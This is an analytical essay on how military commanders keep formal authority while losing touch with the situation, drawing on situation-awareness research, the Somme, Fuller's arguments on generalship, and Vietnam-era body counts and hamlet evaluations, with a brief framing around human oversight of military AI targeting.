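# Authority without comprehension: how commanders and policymakers stay in control formally while losing touch with the situation

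## What it means to hold authority without understanding the situation

A decision maker has authority without comprehension when they still have the right to decide, and still make decisions, but no longer understand the situation their decisions affect. They still receive reports and sign orders. Soldiers and historians described this condition in commanders long before computers existed. Engineers later found something similar in pilots and plant operators who supervise automatic machinery.

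According to a March 2026 white paper on NATO's Lessons Learned Portal, a commander can give orders and so remain "in the loop" while being "decoupled from reality". A person is in the loop if a step in a decision process can't be completed without their approval or action. If the claim is right, it matters because people often offer a human in the loop as the guarantee that machines will not run a war by themselves.

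It is not NATO doctrine, though. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What is the NATO Lessons Learned Portal?* describes a site that relies on users in the alliance and partner nations for its content. Managers at NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre are responsible for the quality of that content and make sure it follows the format and security rules, so a posting has passed some kind of check. But doctrine is text that the member nations have agreed on, and appearing on the portal does not make a posting doctrine. A study of "meaningful human control" over military AI, which NATO's Science and Technology Organization released in January 2026, has a firmer institutional footing, though it is research, not doctrine. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* traces it to a research task group under the organization's Human Factors and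 Medicine Panel.

The white paper also uses the term "automation momentum", which lacks the settled meaning of older terms such as automation bias. It seems to mean that automated steps trigger one another so quickly that the process continues unless someone deliberately stops it. It is hard to deny that a commander can give orders while out of touch, but neither the term nor the central claim establishes how often this happens. We need evidence to determine that, and to explain how it happens.

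### Command, control and feedback

Armies are organized in echelons, levels that run from a squad of about ten soldiers through battalion, division and corps to the national command. Orders pass down the echelons and reports pass up. Command and control is the authority to direct forces, together with the means to send orders and receive information about their effects.

Official definitions of command emphasize authority. *Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), a study for the American research institute RAND, quotes the US Department of Defense's dictionary, which defines command as an authority "vested in an individual" for directing, coordinating and controlling military forces. The dictionary's entry for command and control adds the people, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures that the commander uses. The study also cites Kenneth Allard's comment that the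 commander is legally and professionally accountable for everything those forces do or fail to do. None of this requires the commander to understand the situation, so an officer could meet the definitions in full, and be fully accountable, while knowing next to nothing about the battle.

Understanding comes in with the return half of the traffic. A gun crew fires at a crossroads, an observer sees the shell land two hundred metres too far, and the crew shortens the range. That is a feedback loop: the effect of one action comes back as information and corrects the next. Take away the observer and the gun fires just as well as before, at the same rate and on the same orders, but the crew has no way to hit the crossroads except luck. (Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, compared a loss of this kind to ataxia, in which the muscles work but the sense of where the limbs are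 has gone, as against paralysis.)

Formal control is the recognised right and technical ability to approve, change or stop an action. Effective control is formal control plus enough understanding and time to use it for one's purpose. It cannot require complete understanding, because nobody commanding fifty thousand people can know what each of them is doing. What counts as enough depends on the decision. A general choosing which of two towns to attack needs to know about roads, reserves and the enemy's strength, but can do without the names of the company commanders.

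### What understanding a situation consists of

The standard account of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how pilots and other operators keep track of events. She defines it as having three levels: perceiving the elements around one, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. She presented this definition to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2000, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*.

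A brigade commander is defending a river. At the first level, she sees on her map that a dozen enemy trucks have moved into a wood near the far bank. At the second, she recognises them as bridging vehicles and concludes that the enemy intends to cross here rather than defend. At the third, she works out that the crossing will probably come before dawn, opposite her weakest battalion. A commander who stopped at the first level would have the same facts but be as surprised by the crossing as one who had none. The comprehension that matters for command includes both the second and third levels, though Endsley uses the word only for the second.

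Poor situation awareness appears to matter a great deal in aviation accidents. Endsley cites a 1991 review of 175 military aviation mishaps in which it was the leading causal factor, and her own review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, in which it was a major factor in 88% of those that involved human error. These figures deserve some caution because investigators assign such causes afterwards, when they already know what the crew ought to have noticed, and "lost situation awareness" can become a label for any accident that somebody failed to foresee. The figures also come from cockpits rather than headquarters, so they may not apply to commanders and policymakers.

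In the one case that Endsley works through, a Boeing 757 with a highly experienced crew was approaching Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 when the captain asked for and got permission to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. The map marked Rozo as R, but in the flight computer's database R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The crew entered R, and the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. They took over a minute to notice that they were off course, and then several minutes to work out what had happened. They turned back towards the right course and kept descending the whole time. They knew their altitude, but Endsley finds no indication that they had any idea how close the ground was, and the aircraft flew into a mountain.

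The pilots had complete formal control, since they could have taken over, climbed or turned at any moment. Their instruments gave them a clear and accurate picture of the path they had programmed. Endsley calls this a "false world", meaning a display that is easy to build, looks authoritative, and does not force pilots to compare it with the terrain outside.

### When decisions stop depending on the situation

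Decoupling means that people keep making decisions, but those decisions no longer depend on the actual situation. This happened to that crew, and the white paper alleges the same of commanders. One can test for it by asking whether a different situation would have led to a different decision.

Suppose that a commander rules on 100 proposed targets. Ninety are what the staff believes them to be and ten are mistakes. He approves 81 of the ninety and 9 of the ten. He has said no ten times, he has been visibly busy, and he has approved nine-tenths of each kind:

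P(approve | real target) = P(approve | mistaken target) = 0.9

His rulings therefore separated the real targets from the mistakes no better than random approval at the same rate would have. A commander who fully understood the situation would approve all ninety real targets and none of the ten mistakes. Most commanders presumably fall somewhere in between, so decoupling is a matter of degree.

An approval rate alone is little evidence of whether a commander understands what he approves. A general who approves every target may be signing without looking, or his staff may be sending him only sound targets. To tell which, someone would have to add bad targets to the list and see whether he rejects them.

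### Competency, authority, responsibility

Pigeau and McCann, two Canadian defence scientists, built a theory of command that allows for this sort of mismatch. In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), they report that after a year of intense study they found little consensus among either soldiers or researchers on what the basic terms meant. They had already complained, in the chapter *Redefining Command and Control*, that armed forces get carried away by the allure of technology and that the human part of command gets too little attention. They define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission" and control as the structures and processes that command devises to enable itself and to manage risk.

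Pigeau and McCann divide a person's capacity to command into competency, authority and responsibility. Competency includes physical, intellectual, emotional and interpersonal skill. Authority is partly legal, from the office, and partly personal, from the respect of subordinates. Responsibility is partly the duty to answer to superiors and partly the obligation a person feels without being asked. They want the three to stay in balance, increasing together as an officer rises in rank.

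Someone with a great deal of authority and responsibility but too little competency can issue lawful orders, will answer for them, and may care intensely about getting them right. The model implies that none of this makes up for his lack of competency. More authority only widens the effects of his misjudgements, and a strong sense of duty may make him less willing to hand the decision to someone better placed to make it.

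The model fits this problem imperfectly because competency is a lasting quality, while comprehension comes and goes. A brilliant general whose reports have been wrong for two days is out of touch with the situation but no less competent. The model does help with commanders whose jobs have changed. Judging whether software has chosen a target well is an intellectual skill that a commander may not have learned in thirty years of choosing targets by other means.

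### Three conditions that look similar

Many commanders lack knowledge without being decoupled. Usually they are uncertain and know what they don't know. A commander who cannot tell which of two roads the enemy will take, for example, keeps a reserve between them and sends out patrols. His decisions still depend on the situation, including what he doesn't know about it. Endsley's list of what a military pilot must keep track of includes the confidence level of the information, so on her account a person can be uncertain and still have good situation awareness. The Cali crew, by contrast, were wrong and had no doubts until they noticed the turn.

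Delegation is different again because the commander chooses not to know. Builder and colleagues define a "command concept" as a commander's vision of an operation that informs his decisions while it runs. Ideally, the concept would be so sound, and his subordinates would understand it so fully, that he could leave the battlefield before the fighting began without harming the outcome. Builder and colleagues concede that such ideals are rarely if ever seen in war. But the extreme case shows that a commander can be ignorant of nearly everything and still have his purpose carried out, provided that he understood the situation beforehand and the people on the spot understand it as it unfolds.

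On their theory, a commander must at least hear information that disturbs or refutes his concept. A commander who delegates loses touch with the situation when that information doesn't reach him or has no effect. In their case study of the 1991 Gulf War, events required General Norman Schwarzkopf to speed up his plans, and his command system alerted him to those events. In their study of Operation Market Garden, the airborne attempt in September 1944 to seize a line of bridges in the Netherlands, Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery had expressed his concept clearly, but it was unsound. The command system could not correct its errors, and correct intelligence was ignored.

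Usurpation, finally, means that someone or something else decides. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it. That distinction is real, but it leaves out the case where AI only supports and humans make every decision, which can still lose their connection with events. A decoupled commander keeps the formal control that a usurped one has lost to a rival, and there need not be any rival who understands the situation better.

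### Forty strikes a day

An invented case helps distinguish the ways a commander can come to hold authority without understanding the situation. A corps commander with several divisions under him has effective control over the forty strikes he approves each day from a screen. For each strike, the screen shows a map, a photograph, a one-sentence description of the target, the proposed weapon and an estimate of the number of civilians nearby. He spends two hours a day on this, or three minutes a strike. He approves most, alters some and rejects a few, and the next morning he learns what each one hit. He planned strikes himself for years and asks awkward questions.

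Change one thing at a time, and leave his formal control alone, so that throughout no strike can go ahead without him.

A commander six hundred kilometres from the front still controls which strikes happen, and for relevant reasons, as long as the reports he receives are good. But he can no longer drive forward to look or hear how tired a brigadier sounds across a table, so he depends entirely on what other people think worth sending. Distance alone does not make him lose touch with the situation, but it removes his easiest way of finding out when something else has made him lose touch.

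In the next case, the commander stays near the front, but the numbers he receives are false. Units report decoys as destroyed guns and count some real guns twice. He still controls where his corps fires and how many shells it uses, but not whether this achieves his aim of reducing the number of enemy guns. He has no means of noticing, because the feedback loop appears to be working perfectly, with each day's target list building on the previous day's count.

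A commander may review a list of forty targets on a screen where every entry is true but the summary omits something that matters. One target is a bridge that his own reserve will need next week, and the format has no field for that. In practice, he can refuse a strike for few reasons beyond those the screen displays. Whoever designed the format has therefore made part of the decision for him, very likely without wanting to. He could regain control of that part by asking about what was omitted, if he knew to ask.

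The problem is plainer when a commander has no time. If he must clear a batch of forty strikes in twenty minutes, he has thirty seconds for each. Unlike the general with false numbers, he knows that he has a problem, but he can mostly no longer choose among the strikes. He can still set rules in advance about what may enter the batch, and then let it through or hold up all of it. The term "automation momentum" seems most apt here, because he must explain himself if he holds up the batch but not if he lets it through.

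Suppose instead that he has only monitored the process for months. Staff and software now build the whole list, the information is good, and he has his three minutes. On a normal day he has as much control as before, because there is nothing to catch. But if the process fails, he may not be able to notice and take over, since he would need skills and a mental picture that he has not used since spring. Experiments on people who supervise automation bear directly on whether he could.

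In the last variation he trusts the machine. A program ranks the targets, it has usually been right, and he approves whatever it puts at the top. He has the time, skill and data to check the ranking but does not use them. He still has important control over whether to rely on the program at all. Whether he could regain the rest by paying attention depends on where his information comes from. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* says that meaningful oversight is plausible if the human has independent inputs, but might be illusory if he relies on the same inputs as the machine. If the photograph, the target description and the estimate of civilians all reach him through the program that did the ranking, a suspicious general who spends the full three minutes on each strike may catch no more errors than a trusting one who spends ten seconds.

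## Distance from the fighting

The oldest explanation for why a general keeps giving orders after he has stopped understanding the battle is that he is too far away to see it. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and classic writer on the subject, thought a commander could also be misled by what he did see.

### Clausewitz on reports and friction

In *On War*, Clausewitz estimates that three-quarters of what a commander must reckon with is uncertain. He writes that many of the reports a commander receives contradict one another, even more are false, and most are doubtful. Fear makes this worse, since people believe bad news more readily than good and tend to exaggerate it as they pass it on.

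Contradictory reports are less dangerous than matching ones, because they make an officer stop and check. Clausewitz worries more about the inexperienced officer whose reports all agree, each adding detail to the last, until he makes a hurried decision that soon looks foolish. He says that the law of probability must guide the officer, and a simple calculation shows why agreement can mislead. Suppose a general thinks there is an even chance that the enemy has crossed a river, and a scout's report of this kind is right 70% of the time. If three scouts went separately and all report a crossing, the odds rise to (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If two of them only repeated what the third had told them, the probability is 70%. The general receives three matching reports in either case, but if he were at the river, he could ask each scout where he had been standing to check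 whether the reports were independent.

News can also make a commander less sure. It arrives piecemeal, and each piece undermines one of his assumptions without overturning the plan, so he grows more hesitant as he learns more.

Clausewitz's other great difficulty is friction, the accumulation of small mishaps that separates real war from war on paper. Fog keeps a report from reaching the general. Rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and the cavalry gets stuck in heavy ground. In *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, he counts information as a source of friction, along with danger and bodily effort. He says that people watching from a distance think everything is going easily, and he doubts that anyone can learn otherwise from books. This point is partly about distance, but mostly about a commander's experience. A general who has marched through rain will allow for it when he reads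 a timetable fifty miles away, while a general without that experience may fail to do so even on the spot.

Clausewitz thinks a commander needs *coup d'oeil*, literally a stroke of the eye. The phrase originally meant judging ground and time correctly at a glance. He widens it to mean quickly discovering a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or would find only after long reflection. He says it refers more often to the mental eye than to the physical one, so a general can have it without seeing the battlefield. It applies more to tactics, but strategy needs it too.

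Clausewitz does not trust what a commander sees for himself very far, because sense impressions are stronger than conclusions reached by calm thought. Even a commander who made the plan himself will often think it was wrong when he sees the battlefield. Clausewitz tells him to hold to his first conviction and stand like a rock against the sea. This is good advice when the conviction is right, but a commander who learns to resist false alarms may also resist true ones, as Montgomery's command did when it ignored correct intelligence before Market Garden. Both kinds of resistance must feel much the same to the commander. Clausewitz says that experience and judgement allow him to tell them apart, which is probably true but doesn't help anyone check whether a particular general has them.

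### Moltke and the order that arrives late

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff in the wars of 1866 and 1870, assumed he would be far from much of the fighting. Railways let him bring several armies forward by separate routes, and no one man could ride between them. In his 1869 instructions for senior commanders, he therefore advised them to order no more than necessary and not to plan in detail beyond what they could foresee.

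Distant commanders lose touch with the fighting mostly because of delay. If a report takes four hours to reach headquarters, the staff takes two hours to decide, and the order takes four hours to go back, the order arrives ten hours after the report was sent. An order to hold a bridge is useless if the enemy has taken the bridge in the meantime, but an order to keep the enemy out of the town probably still makes sense, and the officer on the spot can work out how to do it.

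Later German writers made this routine. The Tactical Notebook's *Commander's Intent* advises writing every order as if the messenger carrying a correction will never arrive. It is part of a translated essay, apparently by Clemens Spohn, a Prussian infantry officer of the late nineteenth century. Another part of The Tactical Notebook's translation warns that the higher commander loses control of troops once they have gone into action, so he should not try to force the fight to follow a plan he sketched beforehand. This advice is a precursor of mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and leaves the method to subordinates.

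Limited orders reduce how much a distant commander has to understand, but he must still know whether their purpose makes sense. In 1914 Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth, directed the German armies invading France from headquarters in Koblenz and then Luxembourg, and he lost effective control of them within weeks. *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, named after the German term for this style of command, argues that he needed either a direct line to his army commanders that was always open or a layer of army group commanders, stationed about halfway, who could turn his directives into clear orders. He had neither, and giving few orders didn't help once his armies' movements no longer fitted the plan.

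### Where the telephone line ended

McGrath (2006), in *Crossing the Line of Departure*, a US Army history of command in mobile operations, writes that control became especially difficult once armies had grown and dispersed beyond the commander's direct vision. In 1916 the British and French attacked along a 25-mile front on the Somme, according to Spartacus Educational's *Battle of the Somme*, and no general could have seen more than a fraction of it from any one place.

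A First World War general commanded by telephone. Signallers buried cables as far as the front trench, and he could speak within minutes to a brigadier or a gun battery. Beyond that trench there was no reliable line and no radio that a platoon could carry, so he could not speak to the infantry once they attacked. They sent back runners, many of whom died on the way, or relied on flares, pigeons and observers in aircraft overhead.

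Nobody could count on telling the gunners when the infantry was ready, so the plan set fixed times for them to move their fire from one German trench to the next. If machine-guns held up the infantry at the first trench, the gunners still moved their fire to the second on schedule. They were obeying orders that no longer had anything to do with where the infantry was.

Brigadier Shelford Bidwell argues in his foreword to the psychologist Norman Dixon's book on military incompetence that incompetence alone cannot explain the slaughter, because science had supplied the weapons but not the apparatus for command and control. John Keegan similarly judged in *The First World War* (1998) that generals could neither see nor hear a battle once it had begun, and could hardly make themselves heard in it.

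### The Somme, 1 July 1916

Mines exploded under the German trenches at 7.28 in the morning, and the infantry attacked two minutes later. Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander-in-chief, was at an advanced headquarters near Beauquesne, roughly ten miles behind the line. His diary records what he heard, but he wrote it afterwards and may have tidied the order of events.

| Time | What headquarters believed | What had happened |
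|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Haig writes that the German wire has never been so well cut. | Much of the wire in the north still stands, and the German machine-gunners have survived in deep dugouts. |
| 8 a.m. | Haig's reports have his troops across the German front trenches everywhere. | In the south many are across. In the north, German fire has stopped most of them in no man's land. |
| About 8.30 a.m. | The staff of 29th Division, opposite Beaumont Hamel, take white flares for their own signal of success. | The division's attack has failed, and the flares are German. |
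| 9 a.m. | Haig hears that troops in many places have reached the line set for the first hour. | This is true of parts of the south and of the Ulster Division near Thiepval, and false of most of the north. |
| End of the day | Haig is inclined to believe that few men of VIII Corps, in the north, left their trenches. | VIII Corps has lost about 14,000 men, more than any other corps. |

The misread flares had the worst consequences, because they led the divisional commander to send in part of his reserve to support a success that had not occurred. These troops included about 800 men of the Newfoundland Regiment, who advanced over open ground soon after nine. Only 68 answered the roll call the next day. The commander was only a few miles from Beaumont Hamel, but being that close did not help him learn what was happening there.

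In the morning Haig thought that things were going better than they were. By the evening he knew that VIII Corps had gained little ground, but not why, and he suspected the corps of not having tried, although it was one of his hardest hit.

The National Library of Scotland's *Haig continues attrition despite casualty rate* reproduces Haig's entry for 2 July. He had heard an estimate of over 40,000 casualties, which he thought "cannot be considered severe in view of numbers engaged". The true British figure for the first day was much higher, about 57,000, but 40,000 was already a terrible number, and a general who had the right total might have written the same sentence. In Endsley's terms, Haig failed more in comprehension than in perception. He had also visited two casualty-clearing stations that day and was cheered to find the wounded "in wonderful spirits". But men who had lived long enough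 to reach a clearing station, and who were talking to their commander-in-chief, were a poor sample of those who had taken part in the attack.

Haig wasn't wholly out of touch. Over the following days he gave up the offensive in the north, against the wishes of the French commander Joseph Joffre, and concentrated on the south, where the attack had worked. Events still shaped his decisions, but slowly, and through reports that had been badly wrong on the morning when they mattered most.

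### Fuller's case for going forward

J.F.C. Fuller, a British staff officer in the Tank Corps, watched the army retreat in March 1918 and was still angry about it when he first published *Generalship*, a short polemic, in 1933. He describes army headquarters packing up and moving back, then corps headquarters, then divisional, "dragging the front back with them" (Fuller, 1936).

Fuller argues that a general cannot reason correctly about a battle unless he senses its "moral actualities", such as how frightened, tired or confident the men are. A general senses these by being among the men, and Fuller thinks the modern headquarters takes him away from them. A huge army needs so much supplying that its commander becomes a kind of quartermaster. His staff, which Fuller compares to a paper octopus squirting ink, makes work for him, and he grows old in office routine. The telephone keeps him at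 his desk, and his subordinates at theirs in case he rings. Ulysses Grant, by contrast, controlled five armies in 1864 with a headquarters staff of fourteen officers. Fuller concludes that generals must go back to the front.

Fuller makes two claims, that soldiers fight better when they see their general and that the general understands more when he sees his soldiers. Most of his best stories support only the first. At Fort Donelson in 1862, Grant galloped down a half-routed line shouting at the men to fill their cartridge boxes, and they rallied. In March 1918 Fuller saw a divisional commander standing in the forward line "doing nothing outside showing himself", and everyone around him was confident. Nothing in the story suggests that this commander knew more about the German advance than his colleagues in the rear, though he may have done a great deal of good. Even for morale, shared danger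 may not matter most. *Personality in Leadership*, a 1934 article reprinted by The Regimental Rogue, agrees with Fuller that the Western Front let staffs avoid hardship, and calls this the weakness of command there, but it holds that a commander's personal risk matters less than whether the men know him.

### Whether understanding needs contact

Fuller's examples from Gallipoli do concern a commander's understanding of the situation. When the Anzacs landed in April 1915, the Turkish commander Mustafa Kemal ran ahead of his main body up the slopes to see for himself how far the landing extended and which way it was heading. In August a German general, Kannengiesser, did much the same on Chunuk Bair. He was shot through the shoulder but placed his troops before his men carried him off.

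Going forward worked for them because they only had to decide where to place a few battalions, and they could see where the enemy was coming up. Haig had to decide which of several corps should get the reserves, and he could not have seen the answer from anywhere on the battlefield.

Fuller anticipates the reply that a commander further back sees more, and calls it a fallacy. He argues that a general who panics under fire would also panic in the rear, and should be removed. This is a fair answer to people who defended the rear as a place to keep calm, but it doesn't address the stronger argument that reports from the whole front come together only at headquarters. Fuller partly concedes this point when he says that the general-in-chief of a large army should not stay with the leading troops once the army is fully engaged. He also admits that nobody in his senses would have expected army commanders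 to lead their men across the swamps of Passchendaele, the Flanders battle of 1917.

*The Directed Telescope* (Griffin 1985), a US Army study of commanders' aides, supports a narrower claim, that some things a commander needs to know never get into the written reports. Reports from Napoleon's units often left out leadership and morale, or gave a biased account of them, so he sent aides to look. Someone has to go forward to learn these things, but it need not be the general if an aide can do it.

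### Whether headquarters lost contact

Fuller writes that soon after the attack at Passchendaele began on 31 July 1917, "all contact between the half-drowned front and the wholly dry rear was lost". In a famous story about the battle, a senior staff officer drives up to the battlefield for the first time, sees the mud and bursts into tears. He asks whether they really sent men to fight in that, and his companion tells him that it gets worse further on.

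The military writer Basil Liddell Hart published the story in *The Real War* in 1930, without naming the officer. Later writers identified him as Sir Launcelot Kiggell, Haig's chief of staff. Liddell Hart seems to have heard it second-hand from Sir James Edmonds, the official historian and a keen gossip, and no first-hand account has come to light. Historians have good reason to doubt it. Headquarters knew from reports that the ground was wet. The story can't show whether anyone there understood what those reports meant for a man carrying sixty pounds.

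Tim Travers, in *The Killing Ground* (1987), has better evidence. He used the letters that former officers sent to Edmonds while the official history was being written, many of them franker than the officers would have been while serving. In his account, temperament and custom isolated Haig's headquarters as much as distance did. Subordinates were afraid of Haig and slow to bring him unwelcome views. Haig believed that a commander-in-chief should set the strategy and then leave his army commanders alone, though he did not always do so. Before the Somme he wanted a breakthrough, while Sir Henry Rawlinson, whose army would make the main attack, preferred to take a limited area of ground and hold it. The two could have met to settle this but never properly did, and the plan ended up as a mixture.

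Letters written years afterwards are imperfect evidence, because the writers knew how the battles had turned out and some had reputations to protect. But if Travers is roughly right, moving Haig's headquarters five miles closer would have changed very little, because the people around him would still have been afraid to tell him things.

### Whether going forward would have helped

Fuller claims that, with one exception in the Tank Corps, he could never find a corps or divisional commander at the battle front. He was wrong about this. At Loos, in the autumn of 1915, three British divisional commanders died within about a week: Thompson Capper, George Thesiger and Frederick Wing. Frank Davies and Graham Maddocks, in *Bloody Red Tabs* (1995), count more than seventy British generals who died in the war. Generals as a class therefore did not stay out of danger, but their deaths don't show that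 they understood their battles. Thesiger's death suggests the opposite, since he had gone forward to find out what was happening.

Historians who defend the British command, such as Gary Sheffield in *Forgotten Victory* (2001), argue that going forward usually made a general less useful. He controlled his reserves and guns by telephone, and when he left it he could command only the men within shouting distance. In Fuller's favourite example, Hugh Elles led the Tank Corps into battle at Cambrai in November 1917 from one of its tanks. This was brave and inspiring, but the tank had no voice radio, so he could not direct the several hundred others from inside it.

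Fuller's remedy was to give every commander from brigadier upwards a second-in-command with full power to act, who would run the headquarters while the general was out and take over if he died. The proposal is sensible, but in making it Fuller conceded most of the revisionists' case, because it requires somebody with authority to stay by the telephone. He also expected that small armoured forces would let a general command from a tank, as an admiral commands from a flagship. Armies later put radios in tanks, which removed much of the conflict between seeing the front and controlling the guns, at least for commanders of mobile divisions.

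Physical distance from the fighting does little to settle this argument for either side. On the third day of Gettysburg in 1863, Robert E. Lee was on the field and misjudged what he could see for himself, sending his infantry across open view in a disastrous attack on the Union centre. Fuller praises him for riding out alone afterwards to comfort the survivors, but does not address why being there had not stopped him from ordering the attack. Schwarzkopf was in Riyadh, several hundred kilometres from the fighting, and saw almost nothing of it himself, but he had good reports. He learned in time that he had to speed up his plans for the Gulf War, and he acted on what he learned.

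## Reports and numbers that take the place of the situation

A distant general with worse reports than Schwarzkopf's can usually check them only against other reports, and in a large army many of those are numbers. The best-known case is the American war in Vietnam.

### How an indicator comes apart from the situation

A headquarters cannot measure progress in a war directly, so it tracks an indicator, something measurable that usually accompanies progress. In France in 1944, ground gained was a fairly good indicator, because an army that kept gaining ground would eventually reach Germany.

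When superiors reward the indicator itself, officers whose promotion depends on it want it to rise, and some ways of raising it have no effect on the war. The number can then improve while the war goes badly, and a commander who relies on it loses touch with the war. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that, as a general rule, the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

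A little arithmetic shows when this does harm. Suppose that

reported enemy dead = real enemy dead × reporting factor

where the factor is 1 for an exact count and more than 1 for an exaggerated one. If the real number falls by 10% in a month while the factor rises by 20%, the reported number goes up by 8%, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Headquarters sees a better month when it has had a worse one. Steady exaggeration is less dangerous. If every unit reported 50% too many every month, the totals would be wrong, but headquarters could still tell which months were better. Rewards do their damage by changing the factor, probably most in the units whose commanders are under most pressure.

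### Choosing what to count

When its combat units arrived in South Vietnam in 1965, the US Army had few good ways to measure progress. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a dissertation by a serving army officer, contrasts the war with Normandy, where a general could track his progress on a map. Vietnam had no front line, and holding ground did not mean that anyone was winning.

At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave several goals to General William Westmoreland, the head of Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. The goals included increasing the share of the population living in secure areas and attrition, which meant removing enemy soldiers as fast as the enemy could replace them. Westmoreland thought attrition had to come first. His intelligence chief later explained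 that "to obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted."

The count of enemy dead had to be compared with the number of new men the enemy was bringing in. In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that enemy losses had apparently overtaken replacements, except in the two northernmost provinces. Neither figure was reliable. CIA analysts thought MACV's estimate of enemy strength left out a great many part-time fighters, and the two organisations argued about it for most of that year. The New Republic's *How We Lost* argues that "hard numbers" on enemy dead and enemy strength took on an importance far beyond their actual value.

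Even an exact body count would have been hard to interpret. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, had his staff study firefights from 1966, and they found that the enemy had chosen to fight in most of them. An enemy who can choose when to fight can also limit his losses, so a falling count might have meant either that he was beaten or that he was resting.

In Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, eighteen American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions hunted the 9th Division of the Viet Cong, the southern communist guerrillas, in a province on the Cambodian border. Aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. The Americans reported 1,016 enemy casualties, and General William DePuy, who had taken control of the fighting, was delighted. But according to Daddis, the Viet Cong had stopped fighting after the first week of November and moved closer to their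 bases in Cambodia. They came back when DePuy's troops left, and they kept their political hold on the villages throughout.

Daddis argues that, contrary to the common account, the army in Vietnam measured success by more than body counts. MACV's monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports also covered air sorties, lost weapons, open roads, control of population and territory, and the defences of hamlets. He borrows the political scientist Scott Gartner's term "dominant indicators" for the few measures an organisation relies on when it has more information than it can absorb, and argues that the army never found the right ones. Few officers knew how to gauge progress against an insurgency, and the command never agreed on a strategy whose progress they could gauge. A body count made some sense against North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands, but was little use for judging whether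 a village in the Mekong Delta was getting free of the insurgents.

### How units produced the body count

After a fight, soldiers searched the ground if they still held it, and their company commander radioed a count of enemy dead to battalion. Battalion passed it up to brigade, division and MACV, the American command in Vietnam. The count could be wrong even when everyone reported honestly. The enemy carried away many of their dead, so officers estimated. Infantry and artillery could both claim the same bodies. A dead man in farm clothes might have been a guerrilla or a farmer, and dead men of fighting age were generally counted as enemy.

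Pressure from superiors pushed these errors toward higher counts. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) reports that Kinnard, who served two tours in Vietnam and later became a political scientist, overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general answered, "Well, brigade commanders aren't." In the army's 1970 *Study on Military Professionalism*, quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, junior officers described superiors who gave them quotas and sent them back to recount until they had enough.

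The count could also rise when units killed people who were not enemy soldiers. The 9th Infantry Division under General Julian Ewell, a firm defender of body counts, fought Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969. It claimed nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons. Common Dreams' *The Pentagon Book Club* (2010) reports that American advisers accused the division of driving up its count by killing civilians from helicopters, and that one US official put the civilian dead as high as 5,000. The ratio of bodies to weapons doesn't prove the accusation, since guerrillas hid weapons and comrades recovered them. But the ratio came from the division's own figures and was a good reason to ask who the dead were. The reports may have misled Saigon about the war even if the bodies they counted were real.

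### What the generals thought of the count

In 1974 Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Frank Jones, a historian at the US Army War College, gives the response rate as 64%, or about 111 men, while the blurb at World of Books has 67%. Of those who replied, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American killed, a "misleading device to estimate progress".

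History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reprints a general's comment that many commanders sent false reports to avoid losing their commands. Another general wrote that he never believed the reports of a division commander he had served with. It would be useful to know what he did about those reports, because the totals in Saigon presumably included them.

The survey is good evidence that distrust of the count was widespread among the generals, and the promise of anonymity probably encouraged candour. It is weaker evidence about the count itself. Those who called it inflated made up about 39% of the generals Kinnard wrote to, and the views of the third who did not reply are unknown. The generals were also answering after American combat units had left, when it was easier to criticise. Kinnard asked whether the count was often inflated, not by how much. He later blurred this distinction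 when he told the *Washington Post* that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated".

The historian Guenter Lewy reports in *America in Vietnam* (1978) that Pentagon officials thought enemy body counts needed to be cut by about 30%. That would mean about 143 deaths were reported for every 100 that occurred, and those 100 could include civilians.

### How 100 becomes 161

An error of that size does not require a liar. In the following illustration, the figures are invented. A battle leaves 100 enemy dead, and the number passes up through five echelons. Each rounds it up by 10%, to allow for bodies that the searchers must have missed:

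100 → 110 → 121 → 133 → 146 → 161

The largest addition is about 15. An inspector who compared any report with the one below it would find a modest difference, and the officer would have a reasonable excuse, which might even be true. If searchers did miss one body for every ten they found, the right figure is 110, and the first officer was right to raise the count. The other four repeated the correction because nobody told them it had already been made.

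Combining many reports into one, known as aggregation, hides these allowances. The general at the top sees only a single total for the week. If he knew about the five allowances inside it, he could divide by 1.61 to correct for them, but that wouldn't work if the officers rounded up more in a bad month, because the factor would have changed.

### Grading the hamlets

The army's main attempt to measure something other than fighting was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967. Each month the American adviser in each district graded its hamlets from A, the most secure, down to E, or V if the Viet Cong controlled them. He scored each hamlet on 18 points, half on security, such as enemy military activity, and half on development, such as schools and local government. A computer in Saigon combined the results for more than 12,000 hamlets. The command counted people in hamlets graded C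 or better as "relatively secure" and reported their share of the population.

The averaging could hide what a commander most needed to know. If A counts as 5 and E as 1, a hamlet that scores 2 on every security point and 4 on every development point averages 3, which is a C. Such a hamlet, with a good school but weak guards and guerrillas who visit at night, appears as relatively secure on the map in Saigon.

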